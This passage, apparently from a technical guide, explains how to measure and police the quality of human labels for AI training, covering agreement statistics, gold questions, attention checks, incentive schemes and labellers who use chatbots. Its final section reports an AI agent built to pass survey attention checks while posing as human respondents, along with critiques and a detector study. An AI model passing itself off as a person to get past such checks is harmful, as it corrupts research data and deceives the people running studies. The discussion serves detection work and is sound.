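Labellers also agree more closely on objects with sharp edges. In *MedSPOT* (2026), labellers drew boxes around buttons and other elements of clinical software, and more than 98% of the frames had an IoU above 0.75. For *RipBench* (2026), Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues had two experts mark rip currents, which have no clear edge, in beach videos. Each expert also relabelled 200 of the other's frames without seeing the original labels. Depending on the type of shape, 95–98% of the matched shapes had an IoU above 0.5, but only 52–68% were above 0.75. Requiring an IoU of 0.75 on this dataset would therefore often penalise a model that differs from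 one expert no more than the other expert does.

Overlap scores also leave out objects that only one person marked. For *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five people outlined objects in the same 186 kitchen images. Their outlines had an average IoU of about 0.90, but that figure covers only the 940 objects that all five outlined. For 187 of the 1,422 listed objects (about 13%), they disagreed about whether there was anything to outline.

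Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, count such omissions as disagreement. Their method matches boxes close enough to show the same object, records "no object" for anyone who missed it, and then computes alpha on the resulting table of classes. They set the cut-off for a match by comparing the distances between different people's boxes on the same image with the distances between boxes on different images, which can overlap only by chance. The cut-off is the distance at which a shared object and chance are equally likely explanations. This corrects for chance, which plain overlap scores do not.

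### From agreement to accuracy

On a two-way choice with a right answer, agreement can give an estimate of accuracy. If two labellers work independently and each is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 - a)²

If two labellers choose between two options and each is independently right 85% of the time, they are both right on 72.25% of items and both wrong on 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%. If a fifth of a large pool of labellers answer at random and the rest are careful, with the same 85% accuracy, both labellers are careful in 64% of pairs. Those pairs still agree on 74.5% of items. In the other 36% of pairs, at least one labeller is guessing, so they agree on half the items. Average agreement across all pairs is therefore about 66%.

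The average agreement rate would be the same 66% in a pool where everyone is right 78% of the time, so it can't show whether a few people are guessing or everyone finds the work hard. Each person's agreement rate with the others helps distinguish the two cases. In the mixed pool of careful labellers and guessers, a careful labeller agrees with the others about 70% of the time and a guesser 50%.

The formula also shows why a disagreement rate is not an error rate. When two labels for the same pair differ, only one of them can be wrong. Quan cites studies in which people agreed on 60–75% of preference judgements and concludes that at least 25% of the labels are noise. But if errors are independent, 75% agreement means that about 15% of labels are wrong, and 60% agreement means that about 28% are. Neither figure is an error rate if the pairs have no right answer.

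The weak point of these estimates is the assumption that labellers make mistakes independently, since people often make the same ones. Suppose that everyone chooses a fluent but wrong answer on 10% of items, and that labellers are right 94.4% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 85% of the time overall, but two of them now agree on 91% of items, instead of the 74.5% expected if their errors were independent. Applying the formula to 91% agreement would give an estimated accuracy of 95%. The formula also doesn't distinguish accurate labellers from people who misread the question and consistently pick the worse answer, since accuracies of 85% and 15% produce the same agreement.

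### How well people agree in practice

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI measured agreement across their 2020 training data for summaries. Labellers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, because the team left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

The researchers did little better among themselves. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the easiest, between a model's summary and a human-written one. On one subset, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, though the margins of error overlap. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives a single figure of 76% for this project, which doesn't show how much agreement depends on the summaries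 being compared.

Taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The accuracy formula predicts almost the same gain. If labellers and researchers are each right 83% of the time, a majority of three labellers is right 92% of the time and matches a researcher on 78% of pairs. Perfect labels would match a researcher on only 83% of pairs, because researchers also make mistakes.

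Agreement between researchers was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. This shows that they could settle most of their differences, but the figure isn't comparable with the others because the judgements were no longer independent. Dumitriu and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting only the agreement measured before their two experts discussed the unclear cases, since a later measurement would not have been independent. The experts had a kappa of 0.82 on whether a video frame showed a rip current.

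Newer datasets of chatbot replies often have much higher agreement figures, but developers may calculate them after removing ratings that disagree. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after Nvidia and its vendor clarified the guidelines, removed labellers who often disagreed with others and, for items with up to five ratings, kept only the three closest. It reached 0.791 after they also dropped the items with the widest remaining disagreement. In total, they excluded about half of the ratings.

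*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 after similar filtering. Keeping only the three closest labels raises agreement even if the labels are poor. On a two-way choice, any five labels include at least three that match, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even if five people chose their labels by flipping coins. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer3's six-step scale, but the 0.89 still measures agreement among the labels Nvidia kept, not overall agreement among its labellers. The practice also occurs outside chatbot data. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier study in which kappa rose from a range of 0.10–0.51 to 0.35–0.67 after the researchers kept only sentences with a majority answer and settled the remaining disputes by consensus.

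Image preferences raise the same problem. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) includes a pair of edited images only if all five labellers prefer the same one, so the finished dataset contains no disagreements. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports average "convergence" of 76.5% among the 9 to 19 people who judged each pair of images, compared with 59.9% for an earlier dataset. If convergence means the average share of votes for the winning image, two people picked at random would agree on about 64% of pairs or somewhat more, which is no better than agreement on the summaries of 2020. Ma and colleagues also accepted only labellers who matched professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and the artists' own convergence was 80%.

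In *EditScore* (2025), labellers worked in pairs to rank edited images and settled their differences by discussion. The rankings from one such pair matched the majority vote of the full pool of experts more than 97% of the time. Comparing a pair's rankings with a wider group's is a more useful check on discussed labels than measuring agreement within the pair, because it shows whether another pair would have reached the same result.

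### Why a fixed pass mark does not work

Developers often want a threshold above which labels are good enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. Other fields use different thresholds. According to *Semi-Automatic Acquisition of Domain-Specific Translation Lexicons*, the linguist Jean Carletta suggested in 1996 that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) applies the same two numbers to bounding boxes in images, but treats 0.67 as good agreement.

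The same people can pass or fail an agreement test depending on what they label. Suppose two labellers independently judge 95% of both safe and unsafe replies correctly. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the replies are unsafe, but 0.45 if only 5% are. The lower figure reflects a real problem, since half of the "unsafe" labels in the second set are wrong, but retraining or replacing the labellers may be the wrong response. Having a second person check every reply marked unsafe would take little work and remove most of the false alarms.

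A kappa of 0.6 is a demanding standard for preference judgements. If labellers choose each position about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.6 requires 80% raw agreement. OpenAI's summary labellers, with 72% raw agreement, would score about 0.44. Yet people preferred summaries from a model trained on their labels to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length. A reward model can learn from many imperfect labels if their errors aren't all in the same direction. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025) similarly suggests that a kappa of about 0.4 may be acceptable in large datasets, where errors can average out.

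It is better to set the required level of agreement according to how the labels will be used. A test set used to choose between two models needs more reliable labels than a large training set. A rare class needs its own agreement figure, because the average can hide poor agreement on that class.

### Interpreting low and high agreement

Low agreement can come from hard items, vague instructions or differing values, and each needs a different response. Hard items may need experts or more time. Vague instructions need rewriting. Rewritten instructions may be part of the reason agreement rose in HelpSteer2, but Nvidia also removed labels at the same stage and didn't measure the two effects separately.

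Differing values can lower agreement even when everyone understands the task and works carefully. If 80% of people prefer one reply, two attentive people will agree only 68% of the time. With a 60 to 40 split, they will agree 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. In simulations by Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, agreement was lower when six labellers were split evenly between two conventions than when five shared a convention and one did not. A developer who sees two such groups has to decide which convention the data should follow, or whether to keep both, since more labels from the same people won't settle the question.

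Agreement is sometimes low because the items are too alike. In HelpSteer2, agreement on coherence was only 0.428 after all the filtering, far below agreement on helpfulness. Most replies were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so there was little real difference for labellers to agree on. As with the mostly safe replies, this lowers a chance-corrected score even if labellers rarely differ by much, so the low agreement was not a sign that they had misunderstood coherence.

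High agreement needs explaining too. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may share the same blind spots, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing people towards superficial judgements. Labellers will also agree closely, without having judged the content, if they all prefer the longer reply or paste the items into the same chatbot. To find such errors, a developer needs evidence from outside the group, such as a proof checker, a known answer or a specialist who didn't see the labels.

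Agreement can also show which labellers differ from the rest. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* describes a score called rater vitality, which is alpha for the whole group minus alpha without one person. A negative score means agreement rises when that person's labels are left out. The person may be guessing, or may be the only one who noticed that a fluent answer was wrong, so a negative score is a reason to review their work before dismissing them.

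## Catching careless labellers while the work is under way

Agreement scores can't be calculated until several people have labelled the same items. While the work is still going on, developers also want to know whether a particular person is reading what they label. They can test people before they start, mix in questions with known answers, time the work, look for suspicious patterns, show items twice and have an expert read a sample. Each of these checks misses some careless labellers and wrongly flags some careful ones.

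### Entry tests

In an entry test, candidates label items whose answers the developer has already settled. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes the default settings of the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower. Each job opened with a quiz of ten of these items, called gold questions, and after that one item in ten was a gold question. The platform trusted workers who had answered at least four gold questions and got 70% of them right.

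A quiz like this is better at catching random clicking when each question has more possible answers. Someone who clicks at random has a 17% chance of getting at least seven of ten questions right when each has two possible answers. With ten image classes to choose from, the chance is less than 1 in 100,000.

Entry tests catch candidates who have misunderstood the instructions or don't know the subject. They miss people who concentrate during the test but not afterwards. They also turn away some people who would have done well after a little practice. When the task is to judge preferences, they turn away some careful readers whose tastes differ from the developer's.

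*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) compared testing workers at the start with testing them throughout. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around up to 14 faces per photograph, and their accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers tested them with visible gold questions, which give workers feedback on their accuracy as they work. Testing both at the start and regularly afterwards maintained quality significantly better than doing only one. Warnings and bonuses tied to the results helped further, and the final version raised box accuracy by 7.5% compared with the same task without visible gold. The feedback also trains labellers, but it can bias them towards the examples the developer picked.

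### Gold questions

Labellers usually can't tell a gold question from an ordinary item. According to Checco and colleagues, a good gold set needs unambiguous answers, a close resemblance to the other items, few repeats and an even spread of correct answers. The even spread matters because a labeller who always clicks "safe" scores 90% if nine out of ten gold answers are "safe". Gold sets are usually small, since experts have to settle the answers and labellers are paid for questions that add no new labels.

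The length of the test matters a great deal. Suppose every question has two possible answers and careful labellers get 90% right. Someone who pays attention half the time and guesses the rest gets 70% right.

| Labeller | Correct answers | Passes with 16 of 20 | Passes with 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 96% | 92% |
| Attentive half the time | 70% | 24% | 53% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 0.6% | 19% |

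Suppose that 1,000 labellers take the longer test, and that 100 of them click at random while the other 900 are careful. About 99 of the random clickers fail, and so do about 39 careful labellers who happen to get at least five questions wrong. Careful people therefore make up 28% of the roughly 138 failures. Their share rises when carelessness is rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 clicked at random, about 62 people would fail, and roughly two-thirds of them would be careful.

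With a pass mark of 14, only about 2 of the 900 careful labellers would fail, and only about 6 of the 100 random clickers would pass. However, 61% of people who are attentive half the time would now pass, up from 24%. A developer who mainly wants to remove people who never read the items can therefore use a lenient mark. Catching half-attentive labellers without failing many careful ones takes more questions.

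These figures assume that the answer key is right. If the key is wrong on 2 of the 20 questions, careful labellers will usually be marked wrong on both, and their chance of reaching 16 drops from 96% to 77%. About 210 of the 900 careful labellers would then fail, instead of 39. When many otherwise reliable people miss the same gold question, a wrong key is a more likely explanation than carelessness.

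Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person gives, so someone who labels 400 items would see 20. The rule comes from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price. Spreading the questions through the work and looking at recent results separately also helps, because someone who starts well and then becomes careless can still have a good overall score.

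### Finding gold questions among preference judgements

For preference judgements, the developer first has to find pairs of replies with a clear answer. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed doing this with a reward model, which estimates the probability p that people prefer reply A. The model's certainty is 2 × |p - 0.5|, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for an undisputed choice. The most certain pairs become gold questions, which human experts can check before use.

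Liu and colleagues tried this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model's choice matched the recorded one for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where the model was most certain. One of the six, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4, so a match there doesn't show agreement with people. Reward models can also be certain and wrong. A model that has learned to favour long replies may select pairs in which the longer reply is worse, and labellers who correctly choose the shorter one will fail the test.

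The most certain pairs may also be too easy to catch labellers who skim. Under the two-state model of effort, someone who is attentive half the time gets a near-certain question right 75% of the time. But under the second model Liu and colleagues use, in which low effort shrinks the gap between the two replies' scores, a labeller with an effort level of 0.5 would still pick the right reply 99% of the time on a pair where p is 0.9999. The same labeller would choose the more popular reply only 67% of the time on a pair where 80% of attentive people prefer it. Pairs on which 95% of attentive people agree would catch more skimmers, since this labeller would get them right only 81% of the time, but the other 5% of attentive people would be marked wrong for an honest answer.

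### Attention checks

An attention check tells the labeller which answer to give. Pei and Yue (2022) show examples of the two usual kinds. An instructional manipulation check hides the instruction in a paragraph of directions. For example, the paragraph might tell people to ignore the question below about their feelings and tick only "none of the above". An instructed-response item puts the instruction in the question itself, such as "please click on the answer Agree".

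Attention checks take little work to write, because nobody has to work out a correct answer, and they catch people who have stopped reading. Labellers who scan each item for a planted instruction can pass without judging anything, and AI agents can pass too. The labellers most likely to be wrongly accused are those who take the instruction for a mistake, or for part of the material, and answer the real question.

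Liu and colleagues compared attention checks with gold questions on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. They had 90 people each choose the safer of two replies to nine prompts. For 45 of them, two of the nine were gold questions chosen using a reward model's certainty. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that told them which reply to select. Anyone in either group who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs.

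| | Passed both checks | Missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions are better at identifying good labellers, but their result is weak evidence for this. With only seven pairs per person, a gap of 11 points is about 0.8 of a pair and a gap of 7 points is about 0.5. The two gaps differ by 4 points, and with groups this small the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points, so chance could easily explain it.

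The design also limits what the experiment can show. The researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%, so the results may not apply to the close calls that make up much of a preference dataset. They told participants in advance that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions, which may have made people more careful than usual. One of the attention checks told people to select the less safe reply, although the task was to choose the safer one. Anyone who followed the main instruction failed it, which may partly explain why attention checks did worse. Every participant faced some kind of check, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind improves the work.

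### Time per item and patterned answers

Timing how long labellers take requires no extra questions. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs about 96 seconds to read two 200-word replies, so a person who chooses between them after eight seconds hasn't read both. A labeller who does this on most items is almost certainly not doing the job.

Labellers can easily get around a minimum time by leaving the page open and doing something else before clicking. A minimum also flags people who have good reasons to be quick. A programmer may see in the first line that one reply won't run, and anyone can tell at a glance that a reply is blank. Time logs may also be wrong if labellers switch off the tracking software while they read instructions.

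A single time threshold for all items works especially badly when the amount of work varies, as it does between a photograph with one face and one with 14. It is fairer to compare a labeller's time with trusted labellers' times on the same item, and to do this for many items before drawing a conclusion. A sudden change in a labeller's pace is also worth checking, since it may mean they are tired or have started using a tool.

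Pattern checks detect answers that depend on the position of a reply instead of its content. If the developer shuffles the order of the two replies in each pair, a careful labeller should choose the left one about half the time. Over 400 pairs, the number of left choices will usually fall between 180 and 220. A labeller with 300 left choices either has a strong habit of favouring that side or is paying little attention.

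Careful labellers can choose the same side many times in a row by chance. One who judges 1,000 shuffled pairs has about a 60% chance of producing a run of ten, so a rule that flags any run of that length would eventually flag most careful labellers. A run of 20 is much better evidence of carelessness, because fewer than one careful labeller in 1,000 would produce one by chance over the same number of pairs.

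Ratings are harder to judge this way, because most items may deserve the same score. Most HelpSteer2 replies were coherent, for example, so an honest labeller could give the top coherence score many times in a row. Pattern checks also miss careless labellers who vary their clicks or follow a rule about content, such as always choosing the longer reply. Shuffling spreads the longer replies over both sides, so always choosing them produces no pattern in the positions clicked.

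### Repeated items and spot review

A developer can also show a labeller the same item twice, some time apart, and see whether the two answers match. This doesn't require a correct answer, so it suits preference judgements, where careful people may disagree with each other but should mostly agree with themselves. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the companion paper of February 2025, Liu and colleagues call this self-consistency monitoring. They model the chance that the two answers match as

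P(match) = 0.5 + 0.5 × t × (1 - d)

Here t is the share of items the labeller judges attentively, and d/2 is the share of pairs on which attentive people change their minds. If attentive people contradict themselves 5% of the time, d is 0.1. A fully attentive labeller then gives matching answers 95% of the time, one with t = 0.7 does so 81.5% of the time, and one who clicks at random does so 50% of the time.

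The alternative is spot review, in which an expert labels a sample of the same items and the developer counts how often the two agree. This works poorly on close calls, because a careful labeller often disagrees with a careful expert. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of attentive labellers and 80% of experts prefer A. A labeller who reads every item will agree with the expert 68% of the time, and one who reads only 80% of them will agree 64% of the time. The expert would have to review about 1,900 items to tell these two labellers apart with a 5% risk of error each way. With repeated items, the two would match their own earlier answers 95% and 86% of the time, and about 110 repeats would be enough.

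Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case for spot review, in which the reviewer knows how people's preferences split on every pair. Even then, the reviewer would have to check about 100 to 500 items per labeller to tell adequate from inadequate effort on three of four preference datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. They point out that if someone labels 1,000 items a week, experts would have to review a few hundred of them, and that a company with enough experts for this could have them do the labelling instead.

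Their formula for repeated items, however, assumes that the labeller is either attentive both times or inattentive both times. If attention varies independently between the two showings, a labeller with a t of 0.7 is attentive both times on only 49% of the pairs and matches on 72%, rather than the 81.5% the formula predicts. A developer who put 72% into the formula would conclude that t was about 0.5 and think the labeller much lazier than they are. The comparison with spot review rests on theory and simulation, not on a trial with working labellers. The main simulation of payments assumes that attentive people contradict themselves on only 1% of pairs, which is optimistic for close calls.

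Repeating items doesn't reveal consistent errors. Someone who always prefers the longer reply, or who misread the instructions on the first day, will give almost all the same answers the second time. So will someone who always clicks on the left, unless the developer swaps the two replies, which makes that person contradict themselves on every repeat. Labellers may also remember an item and repeat their first answer without thinking. The check is also unfair to careful labellers who have no settled preference between two similar replies and choose differently the second time.

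Spot review is still useful for finding out why a labeller's answers are unusual. A reviewer who reads 20 items can't measure effort precisely, but may notice that the labeller has misunderstood a rule or is giving high ratings to answers with broken links. These problems are easier to spot when labellers give written reasons for their choices. The reviewer can also be wrong, particularly on matters of taste, so the developer should treat the review as one opinion.

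### Bonuses and the pass mark

A developer can base labellers' pay on their results on gold questions or repeated items. The simplest arrangement is a base payment plus a bonus for passing the test. Liu and colleagues (May 2025) analyse how labellers would respond if they knew the pass mark, disliked risk and weighed the bonus against the effort of earning it.

A longer test is a large improvement if labellers never change their habits. A labeller who gets 90% of questions right fails a test with an 80% pass mark 4.3% of the time if it has 20 questions, and less than 0.1% of the time if it has 100. But labellers who know this can take less care. If their accuracy slips to 85%, they fail the 20-question test 17% of the time and the 100-question test only 7% of the time. Slipping therefore lowers their chance of a bonus by about 13 percentage points on the short test, but by less than 7 on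 the long one. As the test gets longer, labellers put in less effort and their accuracy falls towards the pass mark.

The developer can respond by raising the pass mark. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 86, a labeller who is 85% accurate fails 54% of the time, which discourages labellers from letting their accuracy slip. However, careful labellers who are 90% accurate now fail 7% of the time instead of almost never, so they lose most of the protection that the longer test gave them.

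This is why Liu and colleagues find that extra gold questions help less than ordinary statistics suggests. For labellers with fixed habits, the chance of failing by bad luck shrinks exponentially with the number of questions n. If labellers adjust their effort, and the developer sets the bonus and pass mark to keep that effort at the desired level, the chance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If that proportion held exactly, going from 25 to 100 questions would cut the chance of failure by a factor of about 2.4.

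*How Humans Help LLMs* compares this bonus with pay that rises steadily with the score. Here Liu and colleagues measure what the company loses because it can't observe effort directly. With a pass-or-fail bonus, the loss also falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n). With pay proportional to the score, it falls as 1/n, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter. No other contract can improve on that rate. Proportional pay also removes the sudden drop in income from missing a mark by one question. However, the May paper notes that it gives the company less control over how much effort labellers choose to make.

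Both results depend on labellers disliking risk. If they care only about their average pay, proportional pay works as well as direct observation, however few questions the company uses. Labellers also have to know the rules to respond this way, and many don't know them.

In a study of real face-labelling work by Hettiachchi and colleagues, neither a bonus after the task nor extra pay for images with more faces improved quality. Bonuses and warnings did help when the researchers combined them with visible gold questions. One possible reason is that workers who see their own mistakes know what to change to earn the money.

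### When labellers share what they know

Labellers can work out which questions are gold by comparing the questions they were given. An ordinary item may go to three people, but a small gold set has to cover everyone, so the gold questions recur more often. Using records from real CrowdFlower jobs, Checco and colleagues showed in 2018 that a group of workers could identify gold questions this way. This became much harder as the share of gold questions rose, so raising that share may be a defence.

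Developers can also retire each gold question after showing it a limited number of times. Another option is to have many people label some of the ordinary items, so that these turn up as often as the gold ones. The developer can then use the extra labels to measure agreement.

In a follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), the same researchers gave workers a tool that pointed out the likely gold questions. The workers spent more time on those questions but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. People who look for such a tool to save effort may behave differently. Even if the work stays good, when workers take extra care over the gold questions, their scores on them no longer measure their accuracy on the rest.

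### Payment by peer agreement

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can pay labellers for matching each other. The simplest scheme pays a bonus whenever two people give the same answer. Suppose a labeller prefers B but expects 80% of the others to choose A. Answering A earns the bonus 80% of the time, compared with 20% for an honest answer. The scheme rewards people for guessing the majority view, so the labels no longer show how opinion is divided.

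Paying labellers when their answers match also rewards people who click A on every item. The developer can prevent this by taking the rate at which two people's answers match on the same item and subtracting the rate at which they match on different items, much as kappa subtracts chance agreement. People who always click A match 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Two careful labellers who are each right 90% of the time match on 82% of shared items and, if A and B are the correct answer equally often, on 50% of different ones, so they earn 32 points.

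Labellers who all choose the longer reply do even better. They agree on every shared item and, if the longer reply is reply A half the time, on 50% of different items. They therefore score 50 points without judging the quality of either reply.

*Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) makes this objection in general form. It analyses algorithms that try to separate informed labellers from uninformed ones without gold questions, and shows that labellers may settle on answers that are easy to coordinate but carry no information about the correct label. This can be an equilibrium, meaning that no labeller gains by being the only one to answer honestly. The result is theoretical, and the paper leaves testing it with real labellers to later experiments.

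Some payment schemes can make honesty the best choice for labellers, but only under restrictive assumptions. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) covers only yes-or-no reports and leaves open how to design efficient, collusion-resistant payments for richer answers. It also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is. A choice between two replies fits the yes-or-no format, but it may well break the assumption of shared beliefs, because labellers with different tastes may expect different answers from their peers.

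Peer comparison is also vulnerable to one person with several accounts. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, describes how such a person can submit the same random answers from each account, so that the platform rejects honest people who worked alone. If an item gets three labels and two come from the same person, the honest labeller is outvoted whenever the answers differ. The survey describes a defence that groups workers with similar answers and then tests the groups with gold questions.

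Outside evidence can also deter ordinary collusion. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) lets the platform use an expensive but accurate check on workers' effort, and uses reinforcement learning to decide when to pay for it. The developer of a preference dataset could similarly mix in a few gold questions in which the longer reply is plainly worse, so that labellers who had agreed to choose the longer reply would lose money.

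### Warnings, dismissal and appeal

A single failure is a poor reason to dismiss someone, because careful people sometimes fail these checks by chance. In the earlier example, about 39 of 900 careful labellers failed the 20-question test. If everyone who failed took a second test with 20 new questions, only about 2 of those 39 would fail again, compared with nearly all of the random clickers. This works if the careful labellers failed the first test through bad luck. A second test alone won't help someone who has misunderstood a rule and needs it explained first.

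Repeating a test every week without such a safeguard will wrongly fail many careful labellers. A careful labeller who has a 4.3% chance of failing each week has a 41% chance of failing at least once in 12 weeks. Using many checks has the same effect. If a developer runs seven independent checks, each of which wrongly flags 5% of careful people, and dismisses anyone who fails one, about 30% of careful people will lose the work.

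Responding in steps is safer. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which workers whose accuracy fell too low were first warned to reread the instructions, and lost access to the task only if they didn't improve. A developer can also set aside a labeller's recent labels while someone looks into the problem, which protects the dataset before anyone has decided whether the labeller is at fault.

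Labellers who appeal need to see the questions they missed, not just hear that their "quality" was too low. They may then be able to show that the answer key is wrong or that the instructions allow two answers. Once shown, these questions can't be reused as checks, so it helps to keep spares. If an appeal shows that the key is wrong, the developer should rescore everyone who saw that question, because other careful people may have failed for the same reason.

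The decision to pay a labeller should be separate from the decision to dismiss them. A developer who refuses to pay for rejected work but keeps the labels gets free labels from every false accusation, and so has little reason to look for its own mistakes. Paying for completed work unless there is clear evidence of fraud removes that incentive. It also gives honest labellers less reason to protect their income by hiding uncertainty, copying the expected answer or sharing lists of gold questions.

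## Labellers who use AI or answer wrongly on purpose

Developers use gold questions, repeated items and attention checks to catch labellers who have stopped judging the items themselves. These checks can miss a labeller who pastes each item into a chatbot, because the chatbot gives an answer that fits the item. If a model gets 95% of clear-cut questions right, a labeller who copies its answers has a 99.7% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 gold questions right, compared with 96% for the careful labeller in the earlier example. Copied answers will also match on repeated items if the model gives the same answer each time.

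People who answer wrongly on purpose pass gold questions because they read the items. Clear-cut items make good gold questions, and these labellers can answer those correctly and misreport on others. A labeller who misreports on only one topic may never see a gold question about it. If 1% of gold questions are on that topic, a set of 20 has an 82% chance of including none of them. Developers who worry about a particular topic therefore need to write extra gold questions for it.

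### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI. The report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors who worked on OpenAI projects.

Under the rules in the documents, neither contractors nor the reviewers who check their work may use AI, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers also may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than a single clue, and they must not tell labellers why they suspect them, since that would make AI use easier to hide. According to one document, some projects have more than 10,000 contractors.

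The evidence on how often people break these rules comes from the workers, and it doesn't show what share of the labels came from AI. Two of the three told Cox that people had lost work for using AI, and one said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, the recruiter that two of the contractors worked for, said its contracts ban language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

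Cox reports that reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as frequent dashes, and very fast work. Some honest writers also use dashes often and work quickly. If reviewers keep their reasons secret, those writers can't answer the accusation, which makes an appeal almost pointless. A conversation about a few recent answers would let the writers explain their judgement, and it wouldn't reveal what the reviewers look for.

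### How common AI use is

The best-known estimates of how often labellers use AI concern written answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on summaries by ChatGPT, then ran it on the workers' 46 summaries. The classifier marked 21 of them (46%) as AI-written at a 50% probability threshold and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. At the higher threshold, it marked none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

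A larger test on Prolific in July 2023 gave similar results. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33–35% of 168 people had used a language model for the same kind of task. The classifier did not use data on copying and pasting, but it marked 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text and 9% when the worker hadn't.

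Asking people whether they used AI gives less reliable figures. In a second experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues found strong evidence that 31 had used AI, such as leftovers from ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text or an impossibly short completion time. Only 11 of the 31 admitted it. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of survey participants said they had used language models to help with open-ended questions. The admission rate may be higher there because the survey asked about past habits, while the Prolific workers had to admit to using AI in a paid task they had just done.

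Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked 155 researchers about their experience between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had observed AI use. The share of answers that came from AI could be much higher or lower than this share of researchers. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported AI use more often (60%), perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting it. People who had trouble with AI use may also have been more willing to take part in the survey. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which the instructions did not forbid.

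These figures all concern written text, which takes people a long time to produce and a chatbot a few seconds. None of the studies measured AI use in preference judgements. Labellers may have less reason to use AI for these, because choosing between two replies takes less effort than writing, but long or technical replies would increase the temptation.

### AI agents that complete surveys alone

An AI agent can also take the whole test without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. Its scores varied with the person it was playing, so they weren't always suspiciously high. It named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly as someone with a postgraduate degree, but only 30% as someone who had not finished high school.

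In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that this shows much less than the title of Westwood's paper suggests. An agent that can complete one survey when someone gives it a link would still need a credible account history to work on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the code, which prevents others from checking the results. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction between passing a test and keeping an account is still fair.

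Evidence from real surveys suggests that few AI agents were taking part. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded preprint by Gordon and colleagues. Their detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In a test, it flagged all 125 AI-completed surveys and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 people, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.4%, so false alarms alone could explain the result for the 12 companies. Westwood points out that outsiders can't test the detector and that Prolific has a financial interest in the outcome.

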